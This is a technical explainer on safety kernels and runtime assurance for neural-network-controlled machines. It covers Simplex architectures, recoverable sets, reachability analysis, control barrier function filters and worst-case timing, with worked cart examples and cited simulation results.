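# Deterministic safety kernels with sub-10 ms response for AI-driven control systems

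## What a safety kernel is and what a 10 ms guarantee covers

A safety kernel is a small trusted component, in software or hardware, that sits between a machine's main controller and its actuators (the motors, valves and brakes through which the controller acts on the world). In every control cycle, the kernel checks the machine's state or the command being sent to the actuators, and overrides the controller if the check fails. The main controller is called the untrusted controller because the safety argument does not assume it is correct. Runtime assurance is the general practice of keeping a system safe by monitoring it and intervening while it operates. A kernel must respond on time as well as correctly, and designers often specify a time limit, commonly 10 milliseconds.

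For example, a motor-driven carriage might carry a tool along a rail towards a barrier, with people working on the far side. A neural network receives camera images and proposes an acceleration for the motor a hundred times a second. Engineers can't test the network on every image it might receive, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256^10,000 possible versions. Mathematical proof can cover many inputs at once, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that it is severely hard to scale when applied directly to large learned models, and that the properties to prove are hard to specify. It is hard to prove that a network recognises people when no one can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a person. A safety kernel on the carriage avoids these problems because it only has to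 establish whether the carriage can still stop before the barrier.

### One cycle through the kernel

The carriage's kernel has four parts: an input for the machine's state, a check, a fallback, and control of the actuator. At the start of a cycle it reads the distance d to the barrier and the speed v from a position sensor on the rail. It then takes the acceleration u that the network proposes and computes where the carriage would be one cycle later, after a time T:

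v′ = v + uT and d′ = d − vT − ½uT²

If the brake guarantees a deceleration b, the carriage needs a distance of v′²/(2b) to stop from there. The kernel passes u to the motor if d′ ≥ v′²/(2b). Otherwise it applies the brake, which is the fallback.

As an invented example, suppose each cycle lasts 10 ms and the brake guarantees a deceleration of 5 m/s². The carriage is 12 cm from the barrier and moving at 1 m/s when the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². After one cycle at that acceleration, the carriage would have 10.99 cm left and need 10.40 cm to stop, so the kernel allows the command. In the next cycle the network outputs the same command, but this time the carriage would have 9.96 cm left and need 10.82 cm to stop. The kernel rejects the command and brakes, and the carriage stops about 6 mm short of the barrier.

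Standstill is the carriage's safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state, which makes its fallback much harder to design. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the brake still suffices, and the kernel checks whether the next state lies inside it. On a more complicated machine, the fallback is a backup controller, a simpler program that takes over when the kernel rejects the untrusted one, as in the Simplex architecture. A kernel can also work as a safety filter. Instead of braking, it would reduce the proposed 2 m/s² to a nearby acceleration that passes the check, if one exists. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set. The filter allows only commands that keep this function from decreasing faster than a permitted rate.

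All of this assumes that the network can reach the motor only through the kernel and cannot corrupt the position reading or delay the kernel's processor. Isolation is the hardware or software separation that enforces these conditions. Engineers test it by fault injection, deliberately causing errors or delays to see whether the kernel responds as claimed.

### From security kernels to safety kernels

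The idea comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with US Air Force computers whose users held different clearances and might be hostile. It proposed gathering the checks on access to programs and data into one mechanism, and named the software portion the security kernel. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. A commercial operating system of the day was too large to qualify, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in its supervisor and supporting software. The same requirements apply to the kernel on the carriage, except that it checks commands to an actuator instead of access to data.

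Proposals to use kernels for safety go back at least to 1983. The most careful early statement is *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989), which concludes that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", cases in which the system does something forbidden. The carriage's kernel can stop the network from driving into the barrier, but it cannot make the carriage deliver its tool by blocking commands. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) states formally that a safety property P must hold after every possible sequence α of operations, whether they are inside or outside the kernel.

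∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

The kernel must therefore control the variables in P, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make P false.

The faults a safety kernel can catch depend on where it sits. For traffic lights, Ammann wanted both a kernel inside the controller and the separate hardware unit that ordinary signals already had. That unit watched the lamps and forced the junction into a flashing safe state when it found a conflict. It could catch a short circuit that lit two conflicting greens, which software inside the controller could not. But it applied the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every junction in the country. If a traffic engineer had specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red, the unit would accept a dangerous delay of 5 seconds. A kernel inside the controller would reject that delay because it had access to the junction's own settings.

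The fullest early development of the safety kernel came from the University of Virginia. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (1994), Knight and Wika described a kernel that controls access to all devices and enforces its policies whatever the application software does. They contrasted it with designs that offer safety services to an application, which give no protection if the application fails to use them properly. One of their two cases was an experimental neurosurgical machine that uses six superconducting coils to draw a small magnet, the "seed", through the brain. They identified 42 policies for it, most of them simple. For example, if the seed moves faster than 2 mm per second, the coil currents must go to zero, and the current requested of a controller must stay between −100 and +100 amperes. The other case, a research reactor, had 43 policies, including one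 that the regulating rod must be adjusted at least once per second. Because this policy requires an action, a kernel can satisfy it only if it has its own controller.

Knight and Wika sorted their safety policies into twelve categories and built a prototype kernel for only the six closest to device operation, because including the rest would have added cost and complexity for less benefit. Wika's 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, likewise claimed feasibility only for policies directly related to device operation.

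The restriction is worthwhile because verification takes so much work. Wika and Knight (1994), in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, justified having a kernel on the grounds that engineers can verify properties of a small component and leave the large body of unreliable software around it unverified. Computer scientists call the part on which safety depends the small trusted base; anything outside it can fail without compromising safety. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, illustrate the effort with seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose verification took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. They also point out that the trusted base is usually bigger than the monitor. It includes the sensors and actuators and, in a conventional design for an autonomous car, the perception software that turns raw sensor data into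 obstacles. The carriage needs little such software because the output of a position sensor on a rail needs hardly any interpretation.

### Deterministic in value, deterministic in time

"Deterministic" can mean two things. A component is deterministic in value if the same input and internal state always produce the same output, and deterministic in time if it always finishes within a known bound. A check that searches a list until it finds a match is deterministic in value, but its running time depends on the list, while one that draws random samples for exactly 1 ms is deterministic in time but may give different results for the same input. A neural network with fixed weights can have both properties, since it can run the same arithmetic on every input, yet still output a command that drives the carriage into the barrier. Determinism makes a check's behaviour repeatable and bounded, so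 an engineer can analyse it, but it does not make the check correct.

A task's deadline is the latest time by which it must finish. Buttazzo (2011), in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, classes a task as hard if a late result may be catastrophic, firm if a late result is useless but harmless, and soft if a late result still has some value. Under a hard real-time requirement, a missed deadline counts as a failure, however fast the system is on average. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) describes a middle ground, the weakly-hard model, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any k consecutive cycles. Such a rule could work for the carriage, provided that its check left enough distance for the missed cycles.

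Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware when it runs without interruption. Response time is the time from a task's release to its completion, including any time spent waiting for other tasks. If the carriage's check has a WCET of 0.4 ms, but a network driver on the same processor can delay it by 3 ms, its worst-case response time is at least 3.4 ms, which is the figure to compare with the deadline. Jitter, the variation in a delay from one cycle to the next, is a separate problem because the check above assumes that exactly T passes between readings.

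A low average response time does not show that a kernel always meets its deadline, or that it gives identical answers to identical inputs. Suppose the check runs a thousand times a second and takes 0.1 ms, except that one run in 100,000 takes 50 ms. The average rises only to 0.1005 ms, but the kernel misses a 10 ms deadline about once every hundred seconds. Testing is an unreliable way to find such rare delays. Buttazzo recounts how a timing fault delayed the first flight of the space shuttle: an overload during start-up could push one of the redundant processors out of synchronisation, with a probability of 1 in 67, and intensive testing had not found it. *Safety-critical realtime with Linux* (Corbet, 2017) reports a conference talk in which Wolfgang Mauerer said that a 99% success rate is not good enough. At a hundred checks a second, that rate would mean an average of one late check every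 second.

### The parts of the reaction time

The carriage can still hit the barrier even if the kernel meets every deadline. The safety of the people behind the barrier depends on the end-to-end reaction time, from the onset of the hazard to the actuator's first corrective action. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a sound decision can be out of date before the robot carries it out. The table breaks down the carriage's reaction time, again with invented figures.

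| Part | What happens | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The position sensor produces its next reading | 20 ms |
| Waiting | The reading stays in memory until the kernel's next cycle | 10 ms |
| Computing | The kernel runs its check | 1 ms |
| Communication | The override travels to the brake | 4 ms |
| Actuation | The brake begins to grip | 45 ms |
| Whole chain | | 80 ms |

The designer of this kernel could truthfully advertise a response in under 10 ms, since computing and communication together take 5 ms, but the whole chain takes 80 ms. The worked example assumed that the brake gripped at once, which left 6 mm to spare. With the 80 ms delay, the carriage, moving at 1.02 m/s, covers another 8 cm before it starts to slow down, so it hits the barrier at about 0.87 m/s. A processor ten times as fast would save only 0.9 ms. The kernel computes correctly and on time, but the inequality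 needs an extra term for the distance covered during the reaction time.

Published figures often cover a single link of this chain. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover with a neural network in one software domain and the safety functions in another. Over 10,000 round trips of a 64-byte message between the two, more than 99% took 10 microseconds or less. This is good evidence that the separation adds little delay, but a percentile for one link doesn't bound the slowest message or the rover's reaction time. A commenter on Corbet's article reported an interrupt latency below one microsecond on a system with Jailhouse, a program that partitions a computer, but added that the test involved no real input or output. Ammann's textbook requirement for a reactor, a shutdown command within some interval after a sensor passes its threshold, also excludes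 the time the sensor and the reactor take to respond.

### Where the figure of 10 ms comes from

Ten milliseconds is one cycle of a controller that runs at 100 Hz. It is not a physical threshold, and the reactor rule above allowed one second. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) uses 10 ms as the deadline in a demanding test of schedulers for neural networks. That deadline covers waiting, scheduling overhead and execution, but not the time the brake takes to respond.

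*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026), a preprint on software tools for AI agents, presents roughly 10 ms as the limit within which safety-critical systems must detect and mitigate a fault. It attributes the limit to two functional-safety standards, ISO 13849 at "SIL-3" and IEC 61508. This attribution is doubtful because ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, not SIL, so the preprint is better evidence that engineers use the number than that a standard prescribes it. According to the preprint, fast robotic grasping needs control loops of 1 to 2 ms, so a machine that waited 10 ms would miss at least five cycles. The preprint also compares the execution time of its own software, under 1.2 ms, with the 10 ms limit, but the limit covers both detecting and mitigating the fault, while the execution time does not include the time taken by the sensor or the brake.

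## Proofs for kernels that switch to a backup controller

The carriage and its brake are a simple case of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, partly to upgrade control software safely on a running machine. Like the carriage's kernel, Simplex passes the untrusted controller's command if the backup controller could still keep the machine safe starting from the predicted next state, and otherwise lets the backup controller take over. More recently, Zheng and colleagues have used the design as the runtime layer in their scheme for vehicles and robots that contain large pretrained models.

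### The recoverable set and the induction

Let f(x, u) be the state one cycle after a machine in state x receives the command u. Let β(x) be the command that the backup controller gives in state x, and let U be the set of unsafe states. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe states: R ∩ U = ∅
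- the backup controller never takes the machine out of R: if x ∈ R, then f(x, β(x)) ∈ R

The decision rule is to pass u if f(x, u) ∈ R and to use β(x) otherwise.

A short induction proves that this rule keeps the machine safe. Suppose the machine is in R at the start of a cycle. If the kernel passes the untrusted command, the next state is in R because the kernel has just checked this. If the kernel uses the backup command, the next state is in R by the definition of R. So a machine that starts in R is in R in every later cycle, and R contains no unsafe states. If disturbances such as wind also act on the machine, the next state becomes f(x, u, w), and both the definition and the check must hold for every disturbance w that the designers allow for.

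Nothing in the argument depends on how the untrusted controller chose u. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without touching the proof.

### A cart approaching a wall

Consider a cart, heavier than the carriage, that rolls towards a wall at speed v with a distance d left. Its brake guarantees a deceleration of b = 2 m/s², no command can slow it faster, and the kernel runs every T = 0.1 s. As with the carriage, the brake is enough if the stopping distance v²/(2b) fits into d. If it doesn't, no controller could stop the cart in time. The recoverable set is therefore

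R = {(d, v): d ≥ v²/(2b)}

It remains to check that braking keeps the cart in R. Call the spare distance m = d − v²/(2b). After one cycle of full braking, v′ = v − bT and d′ = d − vT + ½bT², which gives

m′ = d′ − v′²/(2b) = d − v²/(2b) = m

Braking doesn't change the spare distance, so that distance can't become negative. The cart only rolls forwards, so it is closest to the wall at the end of each cycle, and the check therefore also covers the moments between cycles.

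Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. It needs 1 m to stop, so it is in R. If the network's command is to coast, the cart will have 1.1 m left after one cycle and will still need 1 m to stop, so the kernel passes the command. If the command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the cart would have 1.09 m left after one cycle, but it would be moving at 2.2 m/s and need 1.21 m to stop. The kernel rejects this command and brakes, and the cart stops 30 cm from the wall.

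A kernel that tested only the present state would have allowed both commands, because the cart is in R before either takes effect. One cycle later, the accelerating cart would be beyond recovery and would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s despite full braking. Checking that the next state is safe isn't enough either, because a cart 1.09 m from a wall still counts as safe even if it can no longer stop in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that machines have inertia, so by the time the next state is the last safe one, it may be too late to act.

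Phan and colleagues list one option that lets a kernel check only the present state, which is to shrink R by the most margin that one cycle could use up. If the cart's motor can deliver at most 2 m/s², one cycle at the present speed can use up 0.42 m of spare distance, so the kernel would have to brake whenever less than that remained. The cart has only 0.3 m to spare, so this kernel would reject even the harmless command to coast. Prediction is less restrictive because it takes the actual command into account. The kernel can simulate one cycle if the model is deterministic, but otherwise it has to compute every state that the machine could reach in that cycle.

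### Bounding future states within a time limit

Few machines have a recoverable set simple enough to write in one line. If the dynamics and the safety limits are linear, engineers can construct a backup controller and a switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of optimisation problem. Mehmood and colleagues write that there is no direct method for nonlinear machines.

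Reachability analysis, an alternative, computes a set that is certain to contain every state the machine could reach within some period. Engineers traditionally ran this analysis in advance because it takes so much computation, but real-time reachability runs it inside the kernel, within a time limit. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) uses an algorithm small enough for embedded processors. It encloses the possible states in a box with one dimension for each state variable, then moves the faces of the box outwards far enough that no trajectory can escape. The box also includes states the machine could never reach, which can cause a needless takeover but can't make the kernel miss a danger. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), an autonomous vehicle switches to its backup controller when its reachable set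 overlaps an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle.

The time limit determines how tight the bound is. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a procedure that first computes a coarse bound with large time steps, then repeatedly halves the step size and recomputes the bound until time runs out. For example, to bound the cart's braking distance from 2 m/s, the kernel can divide the one second of braking into equal steps and assume that the cart travels throughout each step at the speed it had at the start of that step. One step gives a bound of 2 m, two steps give 1.5 m, four give 1.25 m and sixteen give 1.06 m, while the true distance is 1 m. A cart that has coasted to 1.1 m from the wall can stop in time, but the kernel needs sixteen steps to prove it and has to brake if time runs out after four.

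The kernel must also brake if time runs out before any bound is ready. Braking is safe because the previous cycle's check established that the present state is in R. The kernel needs a timer that can interrupt the unfinished calculation so that the backup command goes out on time.

Whether reachability analysis can produce a useful bound within 10 ms depends on the hardware. Earlier algorithms became more precise the longer they ran, but had no upper bound on execution time. In their work-in-progress paper *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) made such a bound possible by fixing the number of iterations according to the time left before the deadline. Their smallest bound on worst-case execution time (WCET) on an Infineon XMC4500, a small embedded processor, was 32.861 ms, so that version could not guarantee a result within a 10 ms cycle.

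### Checking a stored plan instead of proving the backup controller

A recoverable set belongs to a particular backup controller, so engineers have to analyse that controller in advance. Black-Box Simplex, the design of Mehmood and colleagues, removes this requirement. The kernel always holds one plan, a sequence of commands that it has already verified. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
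2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and then takes the machine to safety.
3. The kernel simulates the plan, or computes its reachable states if the model includes uncertainty.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, the kernel stores it in place of the old one.
5. The kernel sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and deletes it from the plan.

A plan is permanently safe if, under any permitted disturbances, every state is acceptable while the machine follows the plan and then repeats the last command forever. For the cart at 1.3 m, one such plan is to coast for one cycle and brake for ten, which leaves the cart at rest 10 cm from the wall. If the network then proposes to accelerate, no plan that starts by accelerating will pass, so the kernel keeps the stored plan and sends the first of the ten braking commands.

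The safety proof is again by induction, this time on the stored plan. If a plan is permanently safe, the rest of it is still permanently safe after the machine carries out its first command. The kernel replaces the stored plan only with another permanently safe plan. So if the initial plan is permanently safe, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The backup controller can be another neural network, and its output can be wrong. If a check takes too long, the kernel abandons it and continues with the stored plan.

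A kernel that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the machine would do no useful work. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the untrusted controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some permanently safe plan available, the backup controller always finds one, and the kernel accepts every plan that qualifies. These conditions are demanding, but the machine stays safe and only performs worse if they fail.

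The researchers tested the design in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots started evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10, and each had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the next few steps, and the researchers stopped the solver early to make the controllers unreliable. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan with crossing paths at step 11, and the kernel used the stored plan instead. With twelve, the kernel rejected ten plans, and every robot reached its target with a minimum separation of 1.724 units.

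The other set used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft. The untrusted controller steered each aircraft straight across a circle, through the centre. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft, so larger groups took the networks outside their design conditions. The kernel required a separation of 1,500 feet.

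| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The kernel intervened only enough to keep the required distance.

These results support the design's logic more than its use on a real aircraft. The simulated F-16s followed the same equations that the kernel used for its predictions, so the model was correct by construction. The timing evidence is also limited. For the seven robots, computing the reachable states on a laptop took about 1.5 ms with sensor error and 2 ms with disturbances, with no worst-case bound. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers chose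 a new manoeuvre every two seconds. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could look ahead only about seven seconds for each aircraft in that time.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network automatically and retrains it in the meantime.

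The rule for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the rule for letting the network keep it, or the two controllers would alternate every few cycles. One option is to simulate the network several cycles ahead and return control if the kernel would not have to intervene. Another is to wait until the machine is well inside the recoverable set. The choice affects how often the controllers switch but not safety, since the kernel still checks every command after the handover.

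While the backup controller drives, the network runs in shadow mode, where it still proposes commands but they don't reach the machine. A training module simulates each proposed command for one cycle and heavily penalizes those the kernel would reject. In a simulated pendulum task, networks trained on the backup controller's corrections rather than with penalties produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties produced none.

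Phan and colleagues also simulated a rover that had to cross a field of obstacles. The kernel intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network without the kernel from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the average reward was slightly worse than before it began. In a simulated artificial pancreas, where the backup controller can only switch off the insulin pump, retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from all 1,000 to none. Retraining makes takeovers rarer, but 1,000 simulated runs without an unrecoverable command don't prove that the network is safe, so the guarantee still comes from the kernel.

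Some machines need more than one backup controller. A car that has to pull over, for example, might have one backup that merges and stops at a chosen point on the hard shoulder, and a more cautious one that only keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, verify such layered designs with a program logic, a set of rules for deriving statements about programs. Their statements have the form

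A : [P] α [Q] : G

This means that if P is true when the program α starts and A is true throughout, then α ends with Q true and keeps G true throughout. A proof of a fallback from α to β must show that whenever the kernel interrupts α, the state satisfies β's starting condition. This condition expresses in logic the requirement that the machine be in the recoverable set.

Eberhart and colleagues prove that the car avoids collisions and stops where it should if the other vehicles hold their speed. If they change speed, the car may miss its stopping point but still avoids collisions, unless another vehicle hits it from behind. They then ran simulations with a prototype planner from Mazda as the untrusted controller. The car never collided, and it reached its stopping point in every run in which the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, a vehicle in the next lane braked during the merge.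 The car switched to the cautious backup, returned to the first backup when the braking ended, and completed the merge.

The guarantee about the stopping point holds only if the manoeuvre ends, but two controllers that can hand control back and forth might do so forever. Eberhart and colleagues give two ways to prevent this. A counter can limit the number of switches, after which the backup controller keeps control. Alternatively, a timer can make the backup run for a minimum period each time and end all switching at a fixed time.

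### When a premise is false

Eberhart and colleagues' claim that controllers with logical proofs never go wrong is true only while the proofs' assumptions hold, and a real machine can break any of them. In the earlier cart example, the kernel has let the cart coast to 1.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, with 10 cm to spare.

The proof covers only disturbances within the stated bounds. If a wet floor reduces the braking deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.33 m to stop and hits the wall. The designer could have used the lower figure in the rule, but the cart would then brake earlier on dry days. For their robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for disturbances of up to 0.02 in each component of position and velocity per step, and the kernel's calculation does not guarantee safety under larger ones.

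The state estimate also has to be right. If the sensor had read 1.3 m when the wall was only 1.15 m away, the kernel would have let the cart coast to 0.95 m from the wall, and the cart would then have hit it at about 0.45 m/s. A kernel can subtract a known maximum error from d, but someone has to establish that maximum. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the full state, and note that reconstructing it from past observations is error-prone. Estimating the state is even harder when the machine has to find obstacles in sensor data, a problem addressed by a design called Perception Simplex.

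Every induction also needs a valid starting state. The simulated robots started at rest, and the first stored plan for the F-16s was to fly in circles forever. But the surroundings can change later. If a person steps out half a metre in front of the cart, the cart is immediately outside R, and no decision rule can then guarantee that it stops in time.

An incorrect model is probably the hardest of these problems to notice, because everything works in simulation. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an incorrect model on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path while they injected faults into its untrusted controller. The kernel ran every 50 ms, and the backup controllers were simple path-followers. They computed the backup controllers' recoverable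 sets in advance by reachability analysis.

In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, predicting one cycle ahead kept the robot within 1 m every time. Under the same rule, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the real robot strayed by more than 11 m. On the real robot, the kernel held the limit in all configurations only when it predicted 15 cycles (0.75 seconds) ahead. That figure came from trial and error, so the proof no longer accounts for the robot's safety. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model so that the proof can account for it again.

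### Small recoverable sets and needless takeovers

Even when every premise of the proof is true, the kernel may take over far too often. It can only allow states that engineers have proved recoverable, and for a nonlinear machine these may be a small fraction of the states from which the backup controller would succeed. Many designs approximate the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, which is quick to check but often a poor fit. A single set also has to cover all operating conditions, so the worst condition determines its size. When the set is too small, the kernel interrupts the learned controller in harmless situations, and the machine loses the performance its designers chose that controller for.

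One option is to enlarge the set during operation. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined a set computed in advance with real-time reachability and proved that the combination is still safe. On a model of an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier method. The combined method needs more computation in each cycle.

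Jäger and colleagues instead do most of the computation in advance. They computed separate recoverable sets for different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes for each backup controller, and the kernel combines only the sets for the curvatures predicted during the next recovery. They also gave the robot two backup controllers, a slower one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. The kernel lets the untrusted controller continue if either backup could recover. In simulation, this let the untrusted controller go slightly further from the path. The robot was on average 0.44 m off the path when the kernel took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the two backups alone. On the real robot, with a prediction of 10 cycles, each backup alone kept the robot within the 1 m limit, but the robot exceeded it three times when the kernel used both.

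Over 81,749 cycles on the real robot, the method's decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, although the longest observed time is not a worst-case bound. In a final test on an urban track, with a neural network in control and a 12-cycle prediction, the kernel intervened about once per run, for little more than a second at most. This suggests that needless takeovers can be infrequent, but the test consisted of only three runs.

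A safety filter can avoid some takeovers. When the network commanded a cart acceleration of 2 m/s², a filter could have reduced it to 0.9 m/s² and left the network in control.

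## Proofs for kernels that correct each command

In every cycle, a safety filter searches the commands that would keep the machine in a safe set for the one closest to the proposed command. Unlike a Simplex kernel, it may therefore have to compute a new command before the deadline.

### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

Most filters describe the safe set by a function h of the state x, where h(x) ≥ 0 means that the state is safe. For the cart, a natural choice is the spare distance

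h = d − v²/(2b)

with b = 2 m/s², as in the Simplex example. Suppose that the machine follows the model

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the command, f(x) is the change without any command, and g(x) is the effect of the command. The rate of change of h is then

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how strongly h depends on each component of the state. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the actuators can deliver at least one command with

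ḣ ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive constant α, which has the unit "per second". The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero.

If the condition ḣ + αh ≥ 0 holds at all times, a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 stays safe, whatever the network proposes. The derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh) ≥ 0, so e^(αt)h never decreases. Therefore h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0), which is at least zero when h(0) ≥ 0.

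The filter finds its command by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The proposed command is u_p, and u_min and u_max are the actuators' limits. ‖u − u_p‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the command's components. The problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints. The constraints are linear because x is known when the filter runs, so u is the only unknown.

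The cart has one input, its acceleration u, so the program is easy to solve by hand. Since the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed grows at the rate u, the barrier condition is

−v − vu/b ≥ −αh

As before, the cart is 1.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so h = 0.3 m. With α = 10 per second, the condition becomes −2 − u ≥ −3, or u ≤ 1. The motor and brake can deliver any u between −2 and 2 m/s².

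- If the network's command is to coast, u_p = 0 satisfies the condition, and the filter passes it.
- If the network's command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter minimises (u − 2)² over the values from −2 to 1. The answer is u = 1, so the cart accelerates half as hard as the network proposed.

With a single input, the quadratic program therefore clips the command at a limit that depends on the state. When the cart is in the safe set, its program always has a solution, because full braking gives ḣ = 0, which satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0.

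### Early and late intervention

A digital filter acts only once per cycle, so many designs put the condition on the next cycle's state instead of the rate of change. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, a paper from Bosch, use the condition

h(x[k+1]) ≥ (1 − s)h(x[k])

where x[k] is the state at the start of cycle k and s is a number between 0 and 1. The number s is the largest fraction of its present margin that the machine may use up in one cycle. The table applies this condition to the cart, with a cycle of 0.1 s.

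| s | Distance at which the filter starts to slow a cart coasting at 2 m/s | Highest acceleration allowed at 1.3 m and 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m | 0.93 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 1.4 m | −0.48 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 3.0 m | −1.69 m/s² |

The distances follow from the condition because a coasting cart uses 0.2 m of spare distance per cycle, which the filter allows only while sh ≥ 0.2 m. With s = 1, the filter waits until the last safe moment to brake, as the Simplex kernel does. With s = 0.1, it starts to brake 3 m from the wall, gently at first. Wabersich and colleagues recommend small values for machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors, but a small s also slows the machine where the network's command would have been harmless.

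The right value of s depends on the cycle length. With s = 0.1, the machine may use up 10% of its margin in 100 ms if each cycle lasts 100 ms, but about 65% in the same time if each cycle lasts 10 ms. If a designer shortens the cycle without lowering s, the filter intervenes much later.

Finding h is harder. For machines with linear dynamics, Wabersich and colleagues derive it from a control invariant set, a set of states in which some permitted command always keeps the machine inside the set. They define h = 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the set would have to grow or shrink for the state to lie on its edge. A state halfway between the centre and the edge has γ = 0.5, so h = 0.5. This works for any convex invariant set with the machine's resting point in its interior, so engineers can compute the set with existing methods and still tune the filter with s.

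### Computing the answer before the deadline

Engineers can solve the quadratic program in every cycle, work out its solutions in advance as a table of formulas, or train a neural network to approximate part of it.

| Method | Is the running time bounded? | What happens to the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Solver in every cycle | Not with general-purpose solvers; some special ones take a fixed number of steps | It holds if the solver finds a valid answer in time |
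| Formulas computed offline | Yes, by the time needed to search the whole table | It stays the same |
| Learned approximation | Yes, if the program always performs the same arithmetic | It weakens, because the state can stray by an amount that depends on the approximation error |

A general-purpose solver improves a trial answer step by step until the remaining error is small enough. The number of steps depends on the data, which change with the state, and for some methods it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Most solvers have a maximum number of steps, but Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call it cheating to treat this as a timing guarantee, because a solver that stops early may return a poor answer. Their own solver always takes exactly

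N = ⌈log((n+1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n+1))⌉

steps, where n is the number of variables and constraints together, ε is the permitted error and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives 122 steps in every state. Each step uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

In a simulated cruise-control task on a desktop computer, this solver took 0.065 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008 ms. A standard solver took 0.297 ms, with a standard deviation of 0.252 ms. For a hard deadline, the smaller spread matters more than the higher speed. These measurements don't bound the worst-case execution time, because even a fixed number of operations can take longer when other programs compete for the processor's memory. Such a bound needs a separate analysis of the hardware.

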